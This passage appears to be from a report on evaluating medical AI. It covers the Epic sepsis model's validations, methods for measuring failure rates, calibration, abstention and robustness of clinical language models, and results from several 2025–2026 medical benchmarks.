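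Epic had developed the model on data from three health care organisations and, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Researchers at Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and reported an AUC of 0.63 in 2021.

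| Michigan validation, 2018–2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 38,455 |
| Stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Sepsis cases the model flagged in time | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases it missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Flagged sepsis cases in which antibiotics were late | 183 |

About 12% of the patients flagged had sepsis, and doctors were already treating most of those who did. Only the 183 patients in the last row, or one for every 38 flagged, stood to gain much from an alert.

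Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The two sides disagreed partly over the reference standard, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were imprecise and did not define sepsis in the way that matters to patients.

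The timing of the scores also mattered. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital and evaluated the model in three ways.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
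| Only scores before doctors had also ordered a related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model used antibiotic orders among its inputs, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who already suspected an infection. When Kamran and colleagues excluded scores recorded after doctors suspected an infection, the model did no better than chance. Its positive predictive value was 5%, about the same as the share of all stays that involved sepsis (4.9%). This analysis may slightly understate the model's usefulness, since doctors sometimes order tests as a precaution and could still benefit from a warning.

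The Michigan results did not hold at every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A warning system is most needed in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, but another study, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse there.

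In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at four health systems on 227,091 hospital visits. It was better than the old one at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the old one.

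The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a model that detects 60% of the rest would detect only about 42% of all cases there.

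Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Across the same 198,494 visits, the number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

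The choice of patients affected the results even more. The emergency department sent patients home after about two-thirds of the visits, and few of those patients had sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the higher AUC came from distinguishing very sick patients from those well enough to go home, which doctors can usually do without help.

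The second version is clearly an improvement. Whether it saves lives is a separate question, which neither study was designed to answer.

### Which features went with success?

Wide adoption is a poor measure of success here, since CAD and the first sepsis model were both widely used. Four features distinguish the products that worked well in practice from those that did not.

| Product | Task | Reference standard | Test where the product is used | Next step after each output |
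|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiogram software | Many findings, some much harder than others | Diagnosis made without the tracing | Mostly after wide adoption | A physician confirms or corrects the reading |
| CAD | Mark possible cancers | Cancer diagnosed later | After wide adoption | The radiologist decides what to make of the marks |
| AI in MASAI | Rank scans by suspicion and help to find cancers | Cancer diagnosed at or after screening | Randomised trial in a screening programme | One or two radiologists read the scan |
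| IDx-DR | Detect one eye disease | Expert grading of better images | Trial in ten clinics before release | Referral, or repeat screening later |
| First Epic sepsis model | Predict sepsis | Disputed | After wide adoption | Each hospital decides |

CAD failed to improve screening even though it had a bounded task and an objective reference standard. An objective standard makes such a failure hard to dispute, because researchers could check whether each woman turned out to have cancer. With sepsis, Epic and its critics could both be right about their own figures because they had counted different patients.

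CAD had not been convincingly tested in ordinary screening when Medicare began to pay for it. It also had no fixed rule for how a radiologist should respond to a mark. The radiologist could call the woman back or ignore the mark, and in the 2007 study the result was more biopsies but no increase in cancers found. In MASAI, the AI's output determined how many radiologists read each scan, so the trial could measure the effect of a definite rule.

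Testing diagnostic software where it will be used matters because every product with figures from more than one setting performed differently between them. IDx-DR was tested in real clinics before release, so the FDA could base its decision on the 87% sensitivity measured there instead of the 97% measured in the laboratory. Hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model had only the company's own figures, and they were already using its alerts on patients when outside researchers found lower performance.

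Five examples are too few to show which of these features matters most, and the two most successful products had all four. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty. Damage to a retina is already visible in a photograph, while a sepsis model has to predict an illness that may not have begun. Even if a hospital carefully defined the next step after a sepsis alert, the alert would still usually be wrong.

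## How is a failure profile measured?

To measure a failure profile, testers define a subtask and its users, sample cases from the setting where people will use the software, and set a reference standard. They then sort the errors by type and severity, estimate how many a reviewer would catch, and report the results for each subtask with their uncertainty. Rare failures take the most work to measure. For example, to show that a system misses fewer than one emergency in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 emergencies with no misses.

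### Choosing the task, the cases and the answers

"Answering patients' questions" is too broad a subtask to test, because the questions can be about anything from parking to chest pain. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) chose a narrower one, answering questions from patients preparing for a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera). The reference standard was a set of written instructions on what to eat, drink and take, and when. If the instructions did not cover a question, the right answer was to send the patient to a health care provider.

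The cases were less realistic because language models played the patients as well as the adviser, in 250 conversations per model. This protected privacy, but real patients may ask different questions. The protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* (2026) describes a test closer to real use, in which the treating physician checks each AI-written discharge document and records any errors in seven preset categories.

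Sampling only from the setting where a system will be used makes rare conditions hard to study. Since 5.1% of emergency patients with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome, testers would need nearly 59,000 consecutive patients to collect 3,000 cases. They can instead take extra emergencies from past records to measure sensitivity, and use ordinary patients to measure specificity. The extra cases must include mild and unusual ones, or sensitivity will look too high.

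Expert opinion is a weak standard when experts disagree, as they did in the MYCIN studies. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, avoided part of this problem by asking about things that do not exist, such as an invented type of dental brace. Any detailed description of such a brace must be wrong, so grading it doesn't require an expert panel. They put an invention in 45 of their 100 orthodontics questions. The results therefore show how easily models accept a false premise, not how often they err in ordinary use.

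### Sorting errors by type and severity

A single error rate can hide large differences between types of error. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared ward-round records that physicians and two language models had written for patients with acute poisoning.

| Average errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
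| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| All errors | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.38 |

The models fabricated about as much as the physicians but left out more than twice as much. A hospital that checked only for fabrication would have missed the difference. Omissions are probably harder for a reviewer to catch than fabrications, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

What counts as an error depends on the subtask. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (2026) points out that many schemes treat any addition to the source document as an error. That makes sense for a ward-round record, but a cancer patient reading a treatment plan needs explanations that the original lacks. The paper's scheme sorts errors into four types (factual, omission, noise and language) and rates each as minor, major or critical.

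A model's measured failure rate can depend heavily on how severe an error must be to count. Allaf and Ozcan collected 500 answers from five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o. Of these, 449 (89.8%) contained something unsupported, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that could alter treatment. Most of the others had citations that the researchers could not verify, as might be expected from models without a search tool. The share of answers with any unsupported content ranged from 73% to 100% between models, while the share with a serious error ranged only from 10% to 16%. Ranking the models on the broader measure would mostly have reflected differences in their citations.

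Deciding which errors are serious is a judgment, and Allaf and Ozcan made theirs after the main analysis. *Performance stability despite iteration* (2026) describes a common procedure in which two senior clinicians separately rated each wrong answer as high or low risk, then discussed their disagreements. Their definition classed errors involving children, pregnant women or elderly patients as high-risk, which would raise the rate of high-risk errors in a children's hospital regardless of how the software performed.

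A team can also weight errors by severity and add them into one score. If minor, major and critical errors have weights of 1, 10 and 100, 50 minor errors count half as much as one critical error. These weights are value judgments, so readers also need the number of errors at each severity.

The next step is to estimate how many errors a reviewer would catch. Testers can slip known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many get through. Then:

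serious errors that get through = cases × serious error rate × share the reviewer misses

Suppose a system makes a serious error in 20 of 1,000 cases (2%). If reviewers miss 47% of the errors, as the Swedish doctors did with false reports of atrial fibrillation and flutter, about nine of the 20 remain. Reviewers may catch a wrong dose more often than a missing diagnosis, so each type of error needs its own estimate of how often reviewers miss it.

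### How many cases are enough?

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean cases | Failure rate could still be as high as | Approximation, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
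| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, but only for series of more than 30. One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. A team that finds one miss in 3,000 emergencies therefore needs about 1,700 more without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000.

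The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 100 of 3,000 failure-free cases involved pregnant women, the failure rate among pregnant women could still be 3%. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that no feasible test is large enough to provide the evidence needed about the rarest failures, so the case for safety has to rest on something else.

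Treating an observed zero as a true zero can be badly misleading. *The First Positive* considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000 and a test that produced no false positives in 13,000 people. The test's positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill, is 100% if the true false-positive rate is zero, but 4.9% if it is one in 13,000.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Running one case ten times shows whether the answer varies, but it does not make ten cases. Nor do answers from five models to the same question count as five separate cases. In Allaf and Ozcan's data, serious errors clustered on the same questions so strongly that the correlation within a question was 0.83, where 1 means that the models always fail together. The standard correction divides the number of answers by

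1 + (5 − 1) × 0.83 = 4.32

The 500 answers then carry about as much information as 116 independent ones. For generalising to new questions, the published interval for serious errors widens from 10.3%–16.2% to roughly 8%–20%. The design caused some of this clustering, because almost all serious errors had to come from the 45 questions with an invention.

A test may also miss whole types of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses records of people coding with AI to develop an upper bound on the share of cases that would show a type of failure not yet seen. Medical testers could use a similar bound to decide whether their list of error types is long enough.

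Three rows of a finished profile might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Failure | Failures in test | Rate could be as high as | Planted errors that reviewers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses an emergency | 0 of 600 | 0.5% | 9 of 20 |
| Leaves the correct diagnosis off the list | 30 of 300 | 13% | 12 of 20 |
| Omits an important fact from the note | 40 of 200 | 25% | 15 of 20 |

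### When one step depends on another

If a system gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, and errors on different steps are independent, it gets all five right in 0.95⁵, or 77%, of cases. In practice, several errors often affect the same patient. If nobody asks the woman with chest pain whether it spreads to her back, every later step may go wrong. At the same error rate, grouping errors this way leaves more patients with none. If every error affected the same 5% of patients, the system would get all five steps right for the other 95%. If no two errors affected the same patient, it would do so for 75%.

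The exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

chance that all steps are right = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × …

When testers score a single step, they should give it correct inputs, so that earlier errors do not count against it.

Correlated errors are more dangerous when one step is supposed to check another. Suppose the software misses 5% of emergencies and a nurse would also miss 5%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25% of emergencies. But an unusual heart attack can be hard for both to recognize. If the nurse misses half of the emergencies that the software misses, both miss 2.5%, ten times as many. The clustering in Allaf and Ozcan's data suggests that a second language model might also be a poor check, at least on questions with a false premise.

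### Separate rates for misses and false alarms

Suppose an emergency department sees 10,000 patients with chest pain, 510 of whom have an acute coronary syndrome. The department can run its software at either of two settings.

| | Cautious setting | Selective setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99% | 90% |
| Specificity | 60% | 90% |
| Missed emergencies | 5 | 51 |
| False alarms | 3,796 | 949 |
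| Accuracy | 62% | 90% |

The selective setting is far more accurate but misses ten times as many emergencies as the cautious one. The cautious setting prevents about 46 misses but causes 2,847 more false alarms, or about 62 for each miss prevented. It is the better choice only if a miss is more than 62 times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy gives the two errors equal weight, which hardly any doctor would do.

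Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, give the classic rule for a single patient. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

where harm is the cost of treating a healthy person and benefit is the gain from treating a sick one. If the benefit is 50 times the harm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

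Telling a language model how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm did not reliably shift its answers to match when Liu and colleagues tested four older open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They used data on 768 women, some of whom went on to develop diabetes. They told each model that a miss was anything from 20 times as bad as a false alarm to one-twentieth as bad, and worded this in three ways. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording gave answers that shifted consistently in the right direction as the stated ratio changed. When given no ratio, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 88% of the women who developed diabetes and 51% of those who did not, a balance that no clinician had chosen. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would still have to measure how often its own software misses cases and raises false alarms.

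### Confidence and abstention

A system is well calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases where it states 90% confidence, in 60% of those where it states 60%, and so on. A hospital could then let the software answer when its confidence passes a threshold and pass the other cases to a person. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the two numbers that describe such an arrangement:

coverage = cases the system answers ÷ all cases

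selective risk = wrong answers the system gives ÷ cases it answers

In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 8,742 questions from 15 medical datasets. One of their models was Jev, which scores a list of candidate answers without writing out its reasoning. They measured its confidence both by having it choose among the candidates and by asking it separately whether each candidate was correct. The ranges below cover two versions of Jev.

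| Cases passed to a person | Cases Jev answers | Jev's error rate, choosing among candidates | Jev's error rate, judging each candidate separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | About 38% | About 38% |
| 75% | 25% | 9.9–10.0% | 7.6–9.8% |
| 95% | 5% | 4.6–6.0% | 0.5–0.7% |

(The top row averages the 15 datasets equally, while the others pool all the questions.)

Error rates fall steeply, but so does the amount of work the software saves. The average also doesn't show which questions Jev answered. When Du and colleagues set the threshold at 90% confidence and had Jev judge each candidate separately, 70 to 78% of the answers came from two datasets on which it was already more than 94% accurate, and none came from two others. A hospital could buy such a system for its low error rate and then find that it abstains on every case of the kind the hospital needed help with. The profile should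 therefore include coverage for each subtask.

Answers given with high confidence can also be wrong. When choosing among candidates, one version of Jev gave 1,819 answers a probability of 1, and 102 of them (5.6%) were wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which calibration looked good on average but was so poor for under-represented conditions that abstention did harm.

Passing on more cases always looks good if one counts only the software's errors. As *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out, even withholding answers at random lowers the number of errors without improving any decision. A fair comparison sets two systems to the same coverage. It should also include what happens to the cases passed on:

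total error rate = coverage × system's error rate + (1 − coverage) × person's error rate on the cases passed on

When a model abstains, the person gets the harder cases, so their usual error rate underestimates how often they will get those cases wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* also cites an experiment in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model.

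Instead of setting a threshold, testers can let the model choose "I don't know", but models rarely do. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and offered "none of the above" and "I don't know" alongside three wrong answers. On difficult published cases, 17 models chose a wrong answer 71% of the time on average and "I don't know" 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. When Du and colleagues gave Jev an option to abstain, it skipped some of the harder questions, so its accuracy on the rest was 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher than its original accuracy on the full set. But its accuracy on those remaining questions was 0.1 to 0.3 points lower than when it had answered the same questions without the option.

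Software that cannot yet answer can ask for more information instead of abstaining. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) distinguishes this from handing the case to a clinician. If the software has no record of whether the woman's pain spreads to her back, it should ask her. A profile that counted this question as an abstention would make the software look less useful than it is.

### Does the answer survive a change in the case?

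Testers can also alter a case and see whether the answer wrongly changes or wrongly stays the same. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) replaced medical terms with everyday words or added false information. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* used messy and contradictory accounts. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues removed the images from questions that doctors agreed nobody could answer without them. Du and colleagues changed the answer options.

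| Change | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday words replace medical terms | GPT-4.1-Nano | No change in accuracy |
| False information added | GPT-4.1-Nano | Accuracy fell by 8.0 points |
| Patient contradicts the test results | GPT-5 | Reversed 27% of its correct judgments |
| Same | Gemini 3 Pro | Reversed 10% |
| Same | DeepSeek | Reversed 6% |
| Messy account, question about urgency | All three, and Qwen3-Max | Reversed 5% |
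| Necessary image removed | GPT-5 | Accuracy fell from 66% to 38% (guessing gives 20%) |
| Answer options reordered | Gemma4-31B | 6.3% of answers changed |
| Correct option replaced by "none of the above" | Gemma4-31B | Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 65.9% |

In one of the contradictory cases, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking, and GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis. The stable results on urgency are encouraging, since each model reversed only two of 39 correct judgments. But with so few cases, the true reversal rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

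GPT-5 scored 38% without the images, which is well above chance but a bad sign, because a careful system would have asked for the image. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on these questions because it usually refused to answer, so a test that counts only correct answers would rank the safer behaviour last.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. When Du and colleagues reordered the options, one version of Jev changed 6.3% of its answers, but its accuracy moved by only 0.03 points because about as many answers became right as became wrong. A patient's advice could therefore depend on the order of the options.

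A low reversal rate is reassuring only if the model understood the case in the first place. In the stress tests, a compressed version of a Qwen model reversed 5% of its correct judgments when patients contradicted the evidence, a lower rate than GPT-5's. But it was far worse than GPT-5 at picking out the relevant facts from a noisy account.

Training a model further on medical text does not reliably help. A version of Qwen3-8B trained this way reversed half of its correct judgments on the contradictory cases, compared with 27% for the original. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a comparison of 16 open models on reworded questions, found that medical versions were sometimes more stable than general ones and sometimes less stable.

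The wording of an option can affect a model's answer as much as the facts of the case. When Guo and colleagues removed the correct answer from difficult cases, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" about half the time. It chose the equivalent option 25% of the time when it was worded "I don't know" and 20% when it was worded "I need assistance". OpenAI has since released newer models, so these numbers may no longer describe its best model.

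### Who marks the answers?

Expert marking is slow and costly, so many researchers use another language model to mark the answers. Kaumenova and colleagues compared four language models with human experts as markers of 252 answers about colonoscopy preparation. The most accurate, DeepSeek-R1, matched the experts' marks on 86% of answers. The following counts are inferred from the published figures.

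| | Experts: wrong | Experts: right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: wrong | 23 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1: right | 17 | 194 |

DeepSeek-R1 marked 41 answers wrong and the experts marked 40, so their estimates of the error rate were almost identical. But both marked only 23 of the same answers wrong. A model can therefore estimate an overall error rate well and still be a poor safeguard for individual patients. When Kaumenova and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as a filter, replacing each answer it marked wrong with advice to contact a provider, the error rate fell but some harmful answers remained.

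The errors that a model misses when marking answers may also be the important ones. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 marked the answers of eleven models, including its own, and people checked 760 of the marks. Most corrections concerned dangerous situations such as chest pain and suicidal thoughts, where GPT-5 had given too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a safety step. The researchers work for a company that sells medical AI, but this finding does not obviously favour its products.

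Human markers can say when they don't know enough to mark an answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the harder the questions got, the more answers physicians declined to mark. The two models that agreed best with the physicians never declined, so their mistakes came with no sign that a person should check them.

A sensible compromise is to have a model mark every answer, then have experts check all those it marked wrong and a random sample of those it marked right. In the colonoscopy test, 17 of the 211 answers that DeepSeek-R1 marked right (8%) were actually wrong, and experts would have missed them if they had checked only the answers it marked wrong.

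### Has the model seen the questions?

A model may do well on a published case because the case and its answer were in its training data. Gu and colleagues note that many medical test questions are freely available online. When they tested GPT-5 on questions with the images missing, shuffling the answer options lowered its accuracy from 38% to 32%, and replacing all the wrong options with irrelevant ones lowered it to 20%, no better than guessing. Irrelevant options should make a question easier for anyone who understands it. These results suggest that the questions were in GPT-5's training data but do not prove it, because a model could also have learned which diagnoses tend to appear together in such questions without memorising any of them.

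Rewording a published case makes a model less likely to benefit from having seen it in training, but the model may still recognise an unusual combination of findings. Unpublished cases are safer, and the safest come from patients the hospital treated after the developer finished training the model. When the developer releases a new version, the hospital needs to check that its test cases have not since become public.

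## Which medical tasks do language models do reliably?

Language models have been most reliable at naming a diagnosis once most of the test results are in. They write fluent notes and messages but often leave things out, and their lists of possible diagnoses and plans of care have the same fault. In a test on short patient summaries, the best models of late 2026 rarely missed a serious condition but raised false alarms for more than a quarter of the patients without one. Scores also depend heavily on the marking scheme, so models can look useless at a task in one test even though a model beats doctors at the same task in another.

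### Two studies from April 2026

In April 2026, two teams at Boston hospitals published results on differential diagnosis that seemed to conflict. Rao, Esmail and colleagues' *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that models usually failed at this task, while Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026) found that a model outperformed doctors.

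Rao and colleagues gave 21 models 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They revealed the facts of each case in stages and asked the model at each stage to choose every correct option. The questions covered the differential diagnosis, tests, the final diagnosis, treatment and miscellaneous points. The failure rate was the share of questions that a model did not get completely right. It was lowest for the final diagnosis and highest for the differential, where it often exceeded 80%. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, made the stronger claim in its publicity that all the models failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

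Brodeur and colleagues ran several experiments, most of them with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. The best-known one used the finished o1 and the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two physicians read the text available at three points in each visit and listed up to five diagnoses each time. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told which came from the model, and they could almost never tell. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

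| Information available at | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1's lead was widest at triage, where it succeeded with 9 more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. But the triage row shows only how well o1 diagnosed patients from the little that was known on arrival. The study did not test whether o1 could judge how urgently they needed care, which Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge is often the more important decision in an emergency department. Both physicians were specialists in internal medicine, so the study does not show how o1 would compare with emergency physicians.

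### How the same list can pass and fail

Suppose the woman with chest pain is having a heart attack, and a model lists a heart attack, acid reflux and a strained muscle. Brodeur and colleagues would count this list as a success because it includes the right diagnosis. Rao and colleagues would count it as a failure if their answer key also included a torn aorta, or if it left out the strained muscle.

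All-or-nothing marking produces high failure rates even when a model is fairly accurate on individual options. If the model classifies each option correctly with probability a, and errors on different options are independent, its probability of failing a question with n options is 1 − aⁿ.

| Accuracy on each option | Failure rate with 6 options | Failure rate with 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 82% | 94% |
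| 90% | 47% | 65% |
| 95% | 26% | 40% |
| 99% | 6% | 10% |

A model that judges three in four options correctly would therefore fail 82% of questions with six options. Rao and colleagues' other figures suggest that something similar happened with the models they tested. Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and accuracy on the differential diagnosis was only about 8 percentage points lower than on choosing tests. These figures would be impossible if partly right answers had earned no credit, so the accuracy scores presumably gave partial credit while the failure rates did not.

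Strict marking is useful because a patient could die if a list of possible diagnoses omits a torn aorta. But it gives the same mark to a list that omits the torn aorta as to one that adds a strained muscle.

Rao and colleagues also turned off the optional setting that lets some models work through a problem before answering, whereas o1 is built to do this. They had no human comparison, so, as with MYCIN's early scores, nobody knows whether doctors would fail less than 80% of the time on the same questions. However, the teaching cases were public, so the models may have been trained on them, which would make their scores too high.

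In both studies, models did better as they received more information, as did the physicians in Boston. Even by the more lenient standard, o1 missed the diagnosis at triage for one patient in three, with nothing very close to it on its list.

Brodeur and colleagues also measured what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on o1-preview's lists. In 18 teaching cases the median was 92%, not significantly better than for GPT-4, senior physicians or physicians in training. The model's advantage in finding the right diagnosis may not extend to listing the dangerous ones, though 18 cases are too few to rule out an advantage there.

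### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues combined each model's five accuracies into a single number, the PrIME-LLM score. They plotted the accuracies on a five-axis radar chart and divided the area of the resulting pentagon by the area for a perfect model.

Neighbouring spokes are 72° apart. If the accuracies on two of them are a and b, the triangle between them has an area of ½ab × sin 72°. For a perfect model the same triangle has an area of ½ × sin 72°. Adding up the five triangles and dividing makes the common factor cancel:

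PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

The score is the average product of neighbouring accuracies. A model that is 88% accurate at everything scores 0.88², or 0.77. Grok 4, one of the best models in the study, scored 0.78, which a reader could easily mistake for 78% accuracy.

The score spreads models out more than plain accuracy does, mostly because it squares the numbers. Uniform accuracies of 81% and 90% become scores of 0.66 and 0.81, so a gap of 9 points grows to 15. Rao and colleagues argue that the score separates models better, but it ranked them almost exactly as plain accuracy had, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

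The order of the spokes also affects the score, although there is no medical reason to choose one order over another. A system that is 100% accurate at three tasks and 50% accurate at two scores 0.65 if the two weak tasks are next to each other and 0.60 if they are not. The effect would be much smaller for the models in the study, whose accuracies varied less between tasks.

A more serious problem is that the score can hide complete failure at one task. A system that always fails at one task and never fails at the other four scores 0.60, the same as a system that is about 77% accurate at all five. If the first system never chooses the right treatment, a hospital needs to know that but can't learn it from the score.

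### Results for each subtask

Several larger tests cover a wider range of medical work. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) reports nine models' results on 37 sets of tasks. In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that use real clinical text in nine languages. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked how often a model's advice could harm a patient, and they have since updated their results to mid-2026.

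Other researchers have focused on how urgently patients need care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), by the clinical software company Cortico Health Technologies, has the most recent results, from October.

The table also includes two results from earlier in this account: the comparison of ward-round records, and Fang and colleagues' simulated consultations.

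| Subtask | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 (MedHELM) | 0.74–0.85 out of 1 |
| Writing notes | GPT-5.1 (ward-round records, 2026) | 1.45 omissions per record, compared with 0.68 for physicians |
| Summarising | Gemma-2-27B, the best of 95 (BRIDGE) | 34.7 out of 100 |
| Patient messages and education | Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 (MedHELM) | 0.76–0.89 out of 1 |
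| Judging urgency | ChatGPT Health, 2026 | Advice not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies |
| Judging urgency | Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 (Cortico) | Missed 1.9% of serious cases, escalated 27.7% of benign ones |
| Listing possible diagnoses | 21 models up to late 2025 (Rao and colleagues) | Often more than 80% of answers not completely right |
| Listing possible diagnoses | o1 (Brodeur and colleagues) | Exact or very close diagnosis among five in 67–82% of cases |
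| Choosing tests | o1-preview (Brodeur and colleagues) | Right next test in 87.5% of cases |
| Choosing tests and other actions | Claude Opus 5 (Fang and colleagues, 2026) | Completed every required action in 44.1% of cases |
| Settling the diagnosis | Claude Opus 5 (Fang and colleagues, 2026) | Right in 90.7% of cases |
| Treatment and the overall plan | 24 systems, mid-2026 (NOHARM) | Potential for severe harm in 2.9–24.6% of cases |
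| Assigning medical codes | DeepSeek-R1, the best of 95 (BRIDGE) | 9.9 out of 100 |

The rows use different scales, so scores of 0.85 for notes and 87.5% for tests do not mean that models do the two tasks equally well. MedHELM appeared in a journal in 2026, but it tested older models, dating from May 2024 to February 2025.

### Notes, messages and codes

In MedHELM, three language models marked each piece of free text for accuracy, completeness and clarity, so the high marks for notes and patient messages partly reflect how models rate each other's writing. When clinicians marked 56 of the same answers, their agreement with the models was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other, 0.43, but neither figure is high. Unlike the counts from the ward-round study, the marks don't show how many errors a note contains.

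The models did best at picking out particular facts from a note and worst at calculating medical values, writing database queries and assigning billing codes. The administrative tasks as a group scored only 0.53 to 0.63.

BRIDGE reports much less encouraging results. The best overall score was 44.8 out of 100, or 55.5 when the prompt included five worked examples. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2, although it had scored 92 on questions from the American licensing examination in an earlier study. The overall scores average several different measures, so 44.2 does not mean that the model was wrong more than half the time. Models scored highest when they had a short list of possible answers, and the best model at sorting texts into categories scored 70.9. They scored much lower when they had to write a summary or answer a question in their own words.

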